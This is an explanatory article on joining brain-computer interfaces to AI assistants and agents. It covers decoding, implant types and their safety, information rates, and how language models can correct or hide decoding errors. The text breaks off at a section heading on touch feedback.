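# Control and oversight of brain-computer interfaces joined to AI assistants

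## What does it mean to join a brain-computer interface to an AI assistant?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer or another device. Most BCI research has aimed to help people who think clearly but cannot move or speak well because of a spinal cord injury, a stroke, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. With a BCI, they can answer yes/no questions, spell words, move a cursor, or control a robot arm. An AI assistant is software that answers requests made in ordinary language or, in newer versions, carries them out by operating a computer.

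Joining a brain-computer interface (BCI) to an AI assistant reduces how much the user has to convey through brain signals. On its own, a BCI needs a signal for each letter or movement. With an assistant, the user can supply part of a sentence, or just its purpose, and software fills in the rest. Much of the argument about who controls the result depends on how much the software fills in, which varies enormously between designs.

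### From recording to feedback

*Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the working of a BCI into five stages. First, sensors record brain activity related to what the user intends. Software then cleans the recording by removing traces of muscle movements and nearby electronics, which could otherwise trigger a command the user never gave. The third stage reduces the recording to a few informative features, such as signal strength in one frequency band. Next, software called a decoder uses those features to estimate what the user is trying to do or say, and picks a command. Engineers train the decoder beforehand on sessions in which the user attempted known movements or words. Finally, the device acts, and the user sees, hears or feels the result. A user who sees the cursor drifting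 left can correct to the right, and with practice can learn which mental effort works best.

A decoder chooses only among the outputs its engineers trained it for, so these systems do not read thoughts in general. A decoder trained to distinguish only "attempted fist" from "rest" will produce a click or no click, whatever else the user is thinking.

Speech decoders have a much larger repertoire. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a 68-year-old Michigan woman whose motor neuron disease has made her speech very hard to understand. Her implant, the Connexus, records through more than 400 electrodes in a part of the brain associated with speaking. Its maker, the Texas company Paradromics (2026), says she had the operation in June 2026. When she tries to say a "p", her mouth may fail to form the sound, but the attempt still shows in her motor cortex, the region that drives movement.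 Software identifies phonemes (the individual sounds of a language) and assembles them into words and then sentences.

### Scalp, vein and cortex

Any decoder's performance depends heavily on where the electrodes are. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical potentials on the scalp. It is cheap and needs no surgery, but the signal is weak and noisy after crossing the skull. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Edelman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways to work around this. One of the fastest displays more than a hundred targets on a screen, each flickering at its own rhythm. When the user attends to one of them, the same rhythm appears in the EEG over the visual cortex. This works well for choosing from a menu but helps little with anything not on it. Chen and colleagues add that 15 to 30% of BCI users never achieve reliable control, even after extensive training.

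Doctors can get closer without opening the skull by going through a blood vessel. The Stentrode, made by the New York company Synchron, is a mesh tube with 16 electrodes. Doctors push it up the jugular vein into a large vein that runs between the two halves of the brain, next to the motor cortex. Chetty, Kacker and colleagues (2025) followed five people with ALS at home for six months to a year. Their preprint, *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*, has Synchron staff among its authors. Each participant produced a click by attempting a movement, such as pressing down with both ankles or making a fist. The signals stayed largely stable, though on average only 10.6 channels per person were usable. One man's brain signal weakened over time, probably because he had learned how little effort a click takes, but his accuracy held up. With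 only a click, a person writing a sentence has to wait for each letter to come round.

Electrodes that penetrate the cortex give the richest signal because they pick up individual neurons firing. The best-known array has 96 electrodes and was first implanted in a patient in 2004, according to the clinical review *Brain-computer interface*. Arrays of this type have let people control robot arms and produce speech. But surgeons must open the skull to implant them, and engineers must often recalibrate the decoder as the signal shifts. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that lie on the brain's surface. They don't pierce brain tissue and they cover a wider area, but they record at lower fidelity.

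Safety data are limited for all the implants. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) collects what is available. In BrainGate, an American trial of penetrating arrays, 14 people carried implants for a combined 12,203 days between 2004 and 2021. Investigators logged 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, or roughly one event for every six months of one person's use. About half were skin problems around the incision or the socket where the wires leave the head. In SWITCH, a trial of the Stentrode, four people had eight mild events in a year, mostly bruising. Scans showed no blocked veins, though the protocol had participants on antiplatelet drugs throughout. A one-year trial of four people cannot establish that implanting a device in a vein is safer. Xing and colleagues also point out that it doesn't show how the vein wall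 reacts later or whether doctors can remove the device.

The review also covers a harm unrelated to surgery. A woman in Utrecht used an ECoG implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those it was her only way to start a conversation. Then control became unreliable, although nobody found a technical fault, and she stopped using it.

All these devices read from the brain. Writing to it, by stimulating neurons with current, has its own risks. Xing and colleagues cite a study of five people who received more than 170 million pulses in the cortex, over 27 implant-years in total, to evoke sensations of touch. On 53 occasions a sensation continued after the pulses had stopped, usually for under ten seconds, and none was painful. Those sessions were intermittent and closely watched, so they don't establish a safe limit for all-day stimulation. In *Brain-computer interfaces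 are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026), the head of the German company Cortec claims that a single implant both stimulated a stroke patient's brain as therapy and let him control a computer. An AI assistant doesn't need to stimulate the brain, because it can answer through a screen or a loudspeaker.

### One message, four places for AI

Suppose a user wants to reply to their sister that they will be late. AI can contribute to the reply at four points, adding something different at each.

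The decoder is the earliest. The user attempts to speak the words, and a machine-learning model turns the neural activity into likely phonemes. At the end of the last word it may score "t" and "k" almost equally, leaving both "late" and "lake" possible. AI here works on the signal itself, and better training can help a good deal. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink, the implant company Elon Musk founded in 2016, now trains its models on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants. In one experiment the company moved a cursor model from one participant to another, keeping 99% of its learned values unchanged, and says the transferred model beat the second person's existing decoder. Those are the company's own results, from a single pair of people. An earlier episode better illustrates how much decoding software can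 help. In 2024 several electrode threads slipped out of the brain of Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, and he lost control of his cursor. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports that the company restored his control by changing the algorithm.

The next component is a language model, software that has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. It rates "I will be late" as far more likely than "I will be lake", so the system chooses "late". It can also suggest "late" as soon as the user has written "I will be". Chen and colleagues describe an EEG system called Neural Spelling that uses a language model to correct errors and complete sentences. The model's predictions act as a prior, meaning an estimate of what is likely before the brain signal is taken into account. A prior corrects many errors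 caused by noise, but it can also replace an unusual sentence with a common one that reads perfectly well and isn't what the user meant.

A copilot helps with movement. If our user steers a cursor instead of attempting speech, she has to reach the messaging app, then her sister's name, then the reply box. The copilot continuously estimates which target she is heading for and pulls the cursor towards it, so she gets there sooner and with less effort. But if her brother's name is just above her sister's, she may end up in the wrong conversation, and she then has to notice and steer away.

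An agent receives the request as a goal and works out the steps: which contact is the sister, which of her messages needs the reply, how to word it, whether to apologise or give a time, and whether to send at once or ask first. The user has moved from process control, in which she directs every step, to goal selection, in which she chooses the outcome and the machine does the rest. With implants, this has barely moved beyond demonstrations so far. Neuralink has linked its device to Grok, the AI assistant from another Musk company, but Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that one participant has tested the prototype and that the company has published no figures on its accuracy or reliability.

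The language model, the copilot and the agent can together be called the assistance layer, meaning AI that completes, corrects, ranks or acts on the decoder's output. A single system may well use several of them, and mistakes then pass from one to the next. If the decoder and language model produce "mister" or the wrong name, the agent receives a well-formed instruction with no sign that the decoding was uncertain. Chen and colleagues, who favour agents, concede that language models produce plausible falsehoods and that the damage grows when a system chains actions together.

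### From Licklider to Merge Labs

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership of this sort in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). He had tracked his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went to preparing to think: looking things up, calculating, and plotting graphs. He argued that computers should do that work while people set the goals and judged the results. He had in mind displays and speech recognition, not electrodes. Jacques Vidal, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, brought electrodes into the partnership and gave brain-computer interfaces their name in a 1973 paper. By 1977 he had people moving an object through a maze on a screen, using their EEG responses to flashes of light.

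Two 2017 essays took the idea much further. In a piece on Neuralink that drew on conversations with Musk and his team, Tim Urban described the slow output of thumbs and voice as the bottleneck between people and computers, and imagined an interface so fast that AI would feel like part of one's own mind. Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, wrote in "The Merge" that humans and machines had already begun to merge through their phones, and that this might continue through implants or close friendship with a chatbot. Both also suggested that merging might be people's best hope of keeping up with advanced AI. An agent that replies to the user's sister is arguably closer to Licklider's idea than to Urban's or Altman's, because the person and the machine remain separate and divide the work.

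Altman has since helped found a company with that name. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (15 January 2026) that it was joining the first funding round of Merge Labs, a research company whose founders include several BCI scientists and, "in a personal capacity", Altman. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites press estimates of about $250 million for the round. Merge Labs wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, send and receive information by ultrasound, and keep implants out of brain tissue. OpenAI adds that fast interfaces will benefit from "AI operating systems that can interpret intent", adapt to the individual and work with limited, noisy signals.

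That is a plan, and the announcement includes no device, trial or result to support it. It is reasonable to think that an interpreter has to add more when the signal is weaker, but when it adds a lot to a weak signal, its mistakes are hard to detect from that signal. The recording method also needs improvement. Edelman and colleagues describe ultrasound as an indirect measure, based on blood flow, that updates only about two to ten times a second and has needed a window in the skull or a sound-transparent skull implant for good results.

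### Three aims, and the people who have implants

Companies in this field tend to blur the distinctions between three aims. Restoring a lost ability means giving someone back speech or the use of a computer. Augmenting healthy people means giving them an interface that outperforms their hands and voice by enough to justify the trouble and, for implants, the surgery. Joining humans to advanced AI is more speculative, and nobody has agreed on what would count as success. Paradromics says that it develops BCIs "to restore and enhance human capabilities", yet its study admits people with severe motor impairment. OpenAI writes of an interface for "anyone". In *The Merge*, a profile of Arbaugh, Vance reports that Musk expects humans and machines to become one.

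Success at restoration does little to establish the other two, because a reliable click greatly helps a person who can no longer move but is of no use to someone with a working thumb. Even for restoration, the evidence is less complete than the demonstrations suggest. Of the 112 studies in the systematic review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, only 17.9% assessed clinical outcomes, while most measured decoding or performance on set tasks.

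Few people have these implants, and nearly all of them received one to restore a lost ability. Neuralink reported "30+ participants" to date in a post of 25 November 2026, quoted in Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), but did not give the number who still use the device. Ten people in the United States and Australia received Synchron's first version, according to Infobae. Some have received the second, but Synchron has paused that trial over a fault in the cable that carries the signals. Paradromics has described one participant. Universities run their own trials, usually with a handful of people each. For example, *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* reports on three people in a San Francisco trial of surface electrodes.

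Worldwide totals vary by source. The review of 112 studies identified 80 different people. Xing and colleagues cite one count of 67, limited to long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another of 214 under broader rules. Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal report in *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces* that no regulator had approved any implanted BCI for the medical market at the time of their survey. Neuralink announced in a November post that the US Food and Drug Administration had given it permission to begin a pivotal trial, the larger study the agency requires before a company can sell a device. Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the permission covers the trial, not the implant, and that Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will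 last.

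## How does brain activity become a task that an AI agent carries out?

In goal selection, the user chooses an outcome and the system works out the steps, whereas in process control the user directs each step. The choice between them matters with a BCI because every signal takes effort and some result in errors.

### Picking a target or steering to it

Audrey Royer and Bin He made the first direct comparison of the two methods in "Goal selection versus process control in a brain-computer interface based on sensorimotor rhythms" (2009). Eight healthy young adults, three of them experienced BCI users, controlled a cursor through scalp EEG in five versions of a task. Three versions used goal selection, in which the brain signal picked the target and the computer moved the cursor to it, and two used process control, in which the user steered all the way. Both experienced users and beginners hit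 more targets in less time with goal selection, and seven of the eight were also more accurate with it. In a 2011 follow-up, Royer, He and a colleague randomly assigned twenty beginners to one method or the other for eight sessions, and the goal-selection group needed less training.

The computer in those experiments had only a few targets to consider and could reach any of them without error, so part of the advantage came from the experimental setup. An agent carrying out tasks on the web has far more possible goals to tell apart, and it makes mistakes while pursuing them.

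Other researchers have looked for goals in the brain areas that plan movement. In the peer-reviewed paper "Decoding motor imagery from the posterior parietal cortex of a tetraplegic human" (2015), Tyson Aflalo and colleagues recorded brain activity from a single participant, a man paralysed from the neck down. While he imagined reaching, the team could decode where he wanted to reach, the path his hand would take and the type of movement. Given the destination, software could work out a robot arm's path by itself. A "goal" here means a place to put one's hand, which is very different from a request such as "move Thursday's appointment". In the prototypes that pass such requests to an agent, the user attempts to say what they want and the decoder transcribes it.

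One interface can therefore offer process control at one level and goal selection at another. Mass General Brigham describes a system from a peer-reviewed study in which two people with paralysis typed by attempting finger movements on a QWERTY keyboard, choosing every letter themselves. If one of them typed "order more coffee" and an AI agent did the shopping, that person would have process control over the sentence and goal selection over the order.

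### How far a few bits go

Researchers usually measure what a user gets across in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. If a user picks from N options and gets the right one with probability P, a formula that Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues brought into BCI research from information theory gives the bits per selection:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

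The first term is the information a perfect selection would convey. The other two are negative and subtract the information lost to errors. With four options and 90% accuracy, the first term is 2 bits, the second is −0.14 and the third is −0.49, which leaves about 1.37 bits. Errors in one selection out of ten therefore remove nearly a third of the information. The formula is exact only if all the options are equally likely and errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones. But people use some options far more than others, and decoders tend to confuse particular pairs, so published rates are approximations.

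Suppose someone with this four-way interface wants to write "running late", which has twelve characters including the space. Choosing among 26 letters and a space takes 4.75 bits per character, so the message takes 57 bits, or about 42 selections. Predictive text lowers the count because the earlier letters often make the next one nearly certain. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that long passages of English carry between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. At 1.3 bits, the message takes about eleven selections. If "tell my sister I'm running late" is one of four items on a menu, the person can choose it with one selection.

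In that last case the user has conveyed only 1.37 bits, however long the message is. The rest was already on the menu or came from software. The user can therefore do more with a few bits by picking a goal than by picking letters. But the user can't pick what isn't on the menu, and the one selection in ten that goes wrong now sends a whole wrong message instead of a wrong letter.

Implant users can send more bits per second than this. Able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse, according to the company figures in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and a Neuralink participant called Nick passed 10 within his first week. On 1 October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32. (Cursor scores like these usually come from a related formula that subtracts wrong selections from right ones.) Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits a second with a delay of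 56 milliseconds, and puts transcribed human speech at about 40. The 200-bit figure comes from benchmark tests that preceded the company's clinical trials, so it indicates how much the hardware can carry, not how much a person can deliberately send through it.

### From "Hey Neuralink" to a finished task

In the clearest case so far, a BCI user gave a goal to an agent through a prototype that Neuralink built in October 2026. The user was a participant in VOICE, an early feasibility study that admits people aged 22 to 75 with severe and irreversible speech impairment, according to TrialX's *VOICE*. The study began in October 2025 and should finish in October 2028. Neuralink then has a year to report results, as FDAAA Trials Tracker's *NCT07224256* shows.

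Neuralink gives its own account in a post of 29 October, "A 72-Hour Engineering Sprint for Translating Thought to Speech". *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*, an article in the fan magazine Tesla Mag, goes through the post item by item. The engineers spent three days at the home of a man who has lost his speech and prototyped eight features with him and his wife. None of the engineers has an implant, so they can't feel whether a design is good or bad, and the company wanted to work beside someone who can.

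To use the agent, the participant silently says "Hey Neuralink" and then a task. The system has to detect that he is trying to speak before it can decode anything. He used to press a button to start and stop each recording, but now software monitors his brain activity for attempts to speak, a function Neuralink calls voice activity detection. The detector can miss an attempt, or it can start when he is only thinking about a sentence. A false start matters more when an agent can act on the decoded words, and the wake phrase presumably guards against this, as it does on a smart speaker.

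The decoder then turns the activity into words. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads in the motor cortex, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A report in the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα, *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026), describes how the company trained the decoder for Kenneth Shock, the second VOICE participant, who received his implant in January 2026. He worked through set sentences, first aloud, then mouthing them silently, and finally only imagining them.

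The user adapts to the decoder as well. During the October sprint, the engineers showed the participant his own signals in real time, so he could try several ways of imagining speech and keep whichever produced the most activity. Neuralink says tuning the model became almost a game.

After the wake phrase, the decoded words go to Grok as a task. If the decoder sends only its top-ranked sentence, Grok receives no information about the decoder's uncertainty.

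Grok then takes control of the operating system and carries out the necessary actions, according to the Russian report *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*. Agents that operate computers generally work in a loop. The software captures the screen, the model picks a click or some text to type, and the software captures the screen again to detect what changed. The participant contributes nothing more after his sentence unless he interrupts.

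All of this was a demonstration with one participant over three days, with Neuralink's engineers beside him, and the account comes from the company. Kazpravda.kz's *Neuralink тестирует новые способы общения с помощью мозговых имплантатов* reports that Neuralink called the link to Grok an early demonstration. According to Chip.pl, the company has not given figures for the link's speed, accuracy or reliability, and Tesla Mag notes that the post gives no figures for the decoding itself.

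A useful report would give the number of tasks the participant tried, how many Grok finished, the delay between the end of his sentence and the completed task, and how often the agent started without being asked. Videos are a poor substitute for these figures because companies can easily hide delay and uneven performance when they edit recorded demonstrations. Paradromics makes this point, and it is right, though it is a competitor with its own product to promote. The everyday scenes in Neuralink's post, in which the participant orders coffee in a public place and phones his wife, show the speech function and not the agent.

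Neuralink also presents the agent as a first example of what a faster link between brain and machine would allow. The next day, Musk posted a prediction that output would vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing within a few years (reproduced in El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma*, 2026). The prototype is not evidence for or against that forecast, since a short spoken command needs no more bandwidth than ordinary dictation.

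### Ten words at a 5.8% error rate

Neuralink has published some numbers for speech alone. On 28 October it announced on X that one participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8% of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. *«Телепатия»* (2026) notes that the company called this comparable to normal conversation but made no direct comparison. English conversation usually runs at around 150 words a minute. Neuralink also lists an item in the journal *Muscle & Nerve*, dated 23 October, which it describes as early data shared at an ALS meeting. So far, the 75-word figure comes from one participant and was reported by the company that makes the device.

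An error rate of 5.8% is probably low enough for casual conversation, but errors matter more in a command to an agent. If each word has a 94.2% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all ten words of a ten-word command are decoded correctly is 0.942¹⁰, or about 55%. Counting "Hey Neuralink" as two more words lowers this to 49%, although a detector that only has to recognise one fixed phrase can probably do better than a general decoder.

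Earlier speech BCIs varied in speed and accuracy. UCSF (2021) reported a system that decoded up to 18 words a minute from a 50-word vocabulary, with a median accuracy of 75%. A later implant from Edward Chang's group at the same university reached 78 words a minute but got a quarter of the words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The newsletter item *A Lost Voice Regained* describes a slower but more accurate system in a man with ALS, which reached 97.5% accuracy by the final session.

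| System | Words a minute | Words wrong | Ten-word command intact, if errors are independent | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF, 50-word vocabulary | up to 18 | 25% (median) | 6% | peer-reviewed, one participant |
| Chang's later system, in Scientific American | 78 | 25% (median) | 6% | peer-reviewed, one participant |
| System in *A Lost Voice Regained* | 31.6 | 2.5% (final session) | 78% | peer-reviewed, one participant |
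| Neuralink's, in *«Телепатия»* | 75 | 5.8% | 55% | company announcement, one participant |

Errors are unlikely to be independent, so the real share of intact commands could be higher. Tiredness or a burst of noise tends to spoil several words together. If all the mistakes fell in one sentence out of every ten, nine commands in ten would arrive intact at the same 5.8% error rate. Many errors are also harmless, since an agent can cope with "a" in place of "the". But a lost "don't" turns a command into its opposite, even though it counts as only one wrong word.

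### Mistakes that a language model repairs or hides

Speech BCIs get part of their accuracy from language models. UCSF's system already had an "auto-correct" function in 2021. The system in *A Lost Voice Regained* went further, generating the 100 most likely sentences from each sequence of phonemes. It ranked them by combining the neural decoder's score with scores from a model of word sequences and a large language model, and a synthetic voice spoke the top-ranked sentence.

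In an example with invented numbers, a user attempts to say "email Maren the draft". On the signal alone, the last word is twice as likely to be "graft" as "draft". The language model assigns "draft" 100 times the probability of "graft" in an email command. Multiplying the odds gives 50 to 1 for "draft", which corrects the error. For the name, the signal gives odds of 3 to 1 for "Maren" over "Karen", but "Karen" is the more common name and the model assigns it 20 times the probability. The combined odds are nearly 7 to 1 for "Karen", so the language model overrides a correct signal.

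The user meant "email Maren the draft". Without the language model, the screen would have read "email Maren the graft", and anyone could have seen the mistake. With the model, it reads "email Karen the draft", and only the user can tell that the name is wrong. Both versions have one wrong word in four, so their word error rate is the same. But an agent would probably work out that "graft" should be "draft", whereas it would have no reason to question "Karen" and would send the draft to her.

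Commands to an agent often contain names of people, files and medicines, which are the words a general language model helps least with. Engineers could give the model the user's contact list, which would make a name such as "Maren" much more likely. But the model would then assign the highest probabilities to the people the user writes to most, making errors more likely when the user wants to reach someone else.

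The user can catch such errors if the system shows the text first. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* describes a peer-reviewed study (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026) in which Casey Harrell, who has ALS, used a speech BCI at home. He could rate the accuracy of each statement and correct it with a cursor. During their sprint, Neuralink's engineers also built quicker ways to fix decoded text, with suggestions in the keyboard.

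### What the command leaves open

Even a perfectly decoded command leaves out details. "Book a taxi to the hospital" doesn't specify the time, which hospital, whether the car needs a ramp or whether to book a return trip. If there are 64 possible quarter-hour time slots, four hospitals and two yes/no questions, specifying these details would take 10 bits, or seven or eight more selections on the four-way interface.

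An agent can fill the gaps in several ways. The user's calendar may show an appointment at three, and past bookings may show which hospital. Failing that, the agent can assume the user wants what most people want, but that is an ordinary car, which is no use to someone in a wheelchair. It can also ask the user, who must make some effort to answer but needs to send only a few bits of information.

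A shorter command gives the decoder fewer chances to make an error but leaves more for the agent to guess. At Neuralink's 5.8% word error rate, and again assuming independent errors, the six-word command arrives intact about 70% of the time. A fuller version, "book a wheelchair taxi to the eye hospital at three today and back again at five", has sixteen words and arrives intact about 38% of the time. With experience, a user can judge which details are safe to leave out, much as people do with a colleague, but only if the agent behaves consistently.

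t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* reports that Grok filled in more for another Neuralink participant, Bradford Smith, by drafting some of his replies on X in 2025.

### Synchron's shorter list

Synchron's best-known AI demonstration left much less for software to interpret. In March 2025 the company and the chipmaker Nvidia showed Rodney Gorham, an Australian who has ALS and a Stentrode, controlling devices in his home through an Apple Vision Pro headset. He could adjust the lights, play music and set off a pet feeder. Each of these actions has a fixed meaning, so once he has picked "feed the dog", the software has little left to work out.

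This approach suits an implant that lets its user do little more than click. By the formula above, a choice among eight items at 95% accuracy conveys about 2.6 bits, which is enough to control the devices in a room. The user could book the taxi only if someone had already put it on the list.

Synchron had connected an OpenAI model to the same kind of signal in 2024. The model suggested replies to a message, and the user picked one. Synchron and Nvidia also announced a plan for Chiral, a large model trained on brain recordings, which might extract more information than a click from a weak signal.

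The smart-home and chat features are both demonstrations. The trial data published since then concern the click. In a five-person preprint, Chetty and colleagues tracked the strength and stability of that signal at home. To show how much the AI adds, a trial would have to give the same people the same tasks with and without it, then count wrong actions and measure the time saved.

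## How do these systems show complex information to the user?

An AI agent that books a taxi has to tell the user which car it found, how much the ride costs and what the agent will do next. The user sees or hears this information, because implants can so far produce only simple sensations. How much the user can absorb therefore depends more on human attention than on the implant.

### Ten bits a second

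The Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that deliberate human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. They count how many different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring variation that makes no difference to the task. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. At Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per character, that is about 10 bits a second. Hitting a key harder adds nothing, since the text stays the same. In an interview with The Transmitter, they explained more simply that the typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that picking one takes about 10 bits.

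Slow fingers could explain that figure, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. There are about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so learning which one it is takes 65 bits. In one world-record solve the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, which works out at 11.8 bits a second. Their survey includes several other ways of taking information in:

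| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a cube before a blindfold solve | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Ten bits a second is clearly a round number, but the senses collect far more than any figure in the table. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the six million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 gigabits a second. Behaviour uses roughly one in every hundred million of those bits.

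Estimates of reading speed also depend on how many bits are counted per character. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) puts reading at 190 bits a second, assuming four words a second, six characters a word and eight bits a character. Computers typically use eight bits to store a character. At one bit per character, the same reader takes in 24 bits a second, close to Zheng and Meister's range.

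Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and catch themselves when they trip, and that including them would make it vastly higher. He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Paradromics makes a more sweeping objection in *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*. The company counts 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, sampled ten times a second, and arrives at 465 bits a second. That calculation treats every sample as a fresh choice, although an elbow's current position largely determines its position a tenth of a second later. The figure would be much lower if Paradromics counted movement the way Zheng and Meister count typing. The company also has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells high-data-rate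 implants. Its better argument is that people get more out of a ball game than a series of left-or-right decisions, and that hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is a poor substitute for seeing it. Someone who wants their sight back has good reason to want more than 10 bits a second, but a user checking what an agent is about to do with their bank account mostly needs a few facts.

A faster link would do little to help a user absorb complex information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) separates three things often called bandwidth: how many signals the hardware can record or produce, how many distinct brain states software can detect or bring about, and how much of this a person can use. Extra electrodes directly increase the number of signals, but how much a person can use depends on attention, which is largely serial. People at a party follow one conversation although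 their ears pick up many, and someone faced with two tasks at once has to delay the second. Delivering text to the brain ten times as fast would mostly leave more of it waiting for the user's attention.

Zheng and Meister predicted that Elon Musk would communicate through a brain implant at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would serve him just as well. Neuralink's later record of 11.32 bits a second fits the prediction, but it was set by pointing at targets with a cursor, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of output. Jiang adds that the existing estimates all come from people acting through their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist, though nobody knows how fast. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that there may be no way to get around the limit of about 10 bits a second with neural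 engineering.

### Summaries and generated menus

If attention is what limits the user, a display helps most by showing less. At four words a second, a 1,000-word document takes a little over four minutes to read, and a 60-word summary takes 15 seconds. However, the user can't tell from the summary what it omits.

In *Symbiotic AI*, Bovo, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) propose showing this kind of information in extended reality, which uses headsets and similar displays to add computer images to the user's surroundings or replace them. Users would state goals through speech, gaze and gesture, and the display would show what the AI is doing and how it reached a conclusion. A headset has more room for information than a laptop screen, but it doesn't make the user read faster. The paper is a short position paper without an experiment.

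BCI users often have to enter their input through the same display that shows them information. *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* (2024) describes EEGChat, a proof of concept that transcribes a question someone asks the user and shows it on a screen. The user then attends to one of several keywords. The system infers the choice from the EEG, and an AI agent builds a full answer around it. The developers chose this method because decoding intentions directly from EEG is difficult. They also had to tune the agent, which made it better at identifying the viewpoint it should take and reduced the wrong information in its answers.

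*An Innovative Brain-Computer Interface Interaction System Based on the Large Language Model* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model builds the menu. The user types a request by looking at flickering characters on a screen, one after another. For a request about the home, software scans the local network for devices and passes their names, functions and current status to the model. The model returns a list of options, such as lights, air conditioning and television. The system shows these as a new set of flickering squares, with flicker rates far enough apart for the EEG decoder to distinguish, and the user picks one by looking at it.

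The same method covers robot arms and drones. If the user types "fly the drone to a specified location and take a photo", the model breaks the job into a flight path, a speed and the photo, and displays these as options. When the request is incomplete, the model fills in the missing details, such as the flight path. The paper describes a design but reports no participants, accuracy or error rates, so it doesn't show how well the design works. It also doesn't test whether users notice when the model has left out a device or filled in a detail wrongly.

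### Displays that respond without being asked

Some displays change without any deliberate choice by the user. NeuroChat, an AI tutor that Dünya Baradari and colleagues presented in 2025, estimates from EEG how engaged a learner is. Chen and colleagues explain that the estimate comes from signal strength in the alpha, beta and theta frequency bands. More beta relative to the other two counts as more engagement. The tutor then adjusts the complexity, style and pace of its explanations. In a pilot with 24 people, participants showed higher engagement than with an ordinary chatbot, both on the EEG measure and in their own ratings, but they didn't learn measurably more in the session. The EEG result is hard to interpret because the tutor adapted its answers to the same kind of measure the researchers used to judge it.

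Other researchers define engagement differently. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026), which tested high-school students, added a fourth band, gamma, to the formula. It found no significant difference in engagement between tasks and notes that the metric may be oversimplified. A small study can miss a real effect, so this doesn't show that such measures are useless, but it does make them a weak basis for deciding what a person sees.

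A display that simplifies itself when the user's workload rises could also remove detail she needs to supervise an agent, because her workload will tend to be highest when a decision is difficult.

Some systems show the user pictures in rapid succession and sort them by the user's brain responses. In a 2006 experiment, Adam Gerson, Lucas Parra and Paul Sajda recorded EEG from five people as they viewed about ten pictures a second. When a picture contained what the person was looking for, the EEG showed a characteristic response within about half a second. Software scored every picture by that response and moved the likely targets to the front. On average, 92% of the targets in a sequence of 2,500 pictures ended up among the first 250, which the person could then inspect at their own pace.

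Showing someone ten pictures a second doesn't get around the limit on human throughput, because each picture needs only a yes or a no. If one in fifty is a target, a perfect answer carries about 0.14 bits on average, so the stream yields about 1.4 bits a second. The method also needs targets that people can recognise at a glance, so it could help someone find a photograph of her sister but not check a contract.

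### Touch and points of light

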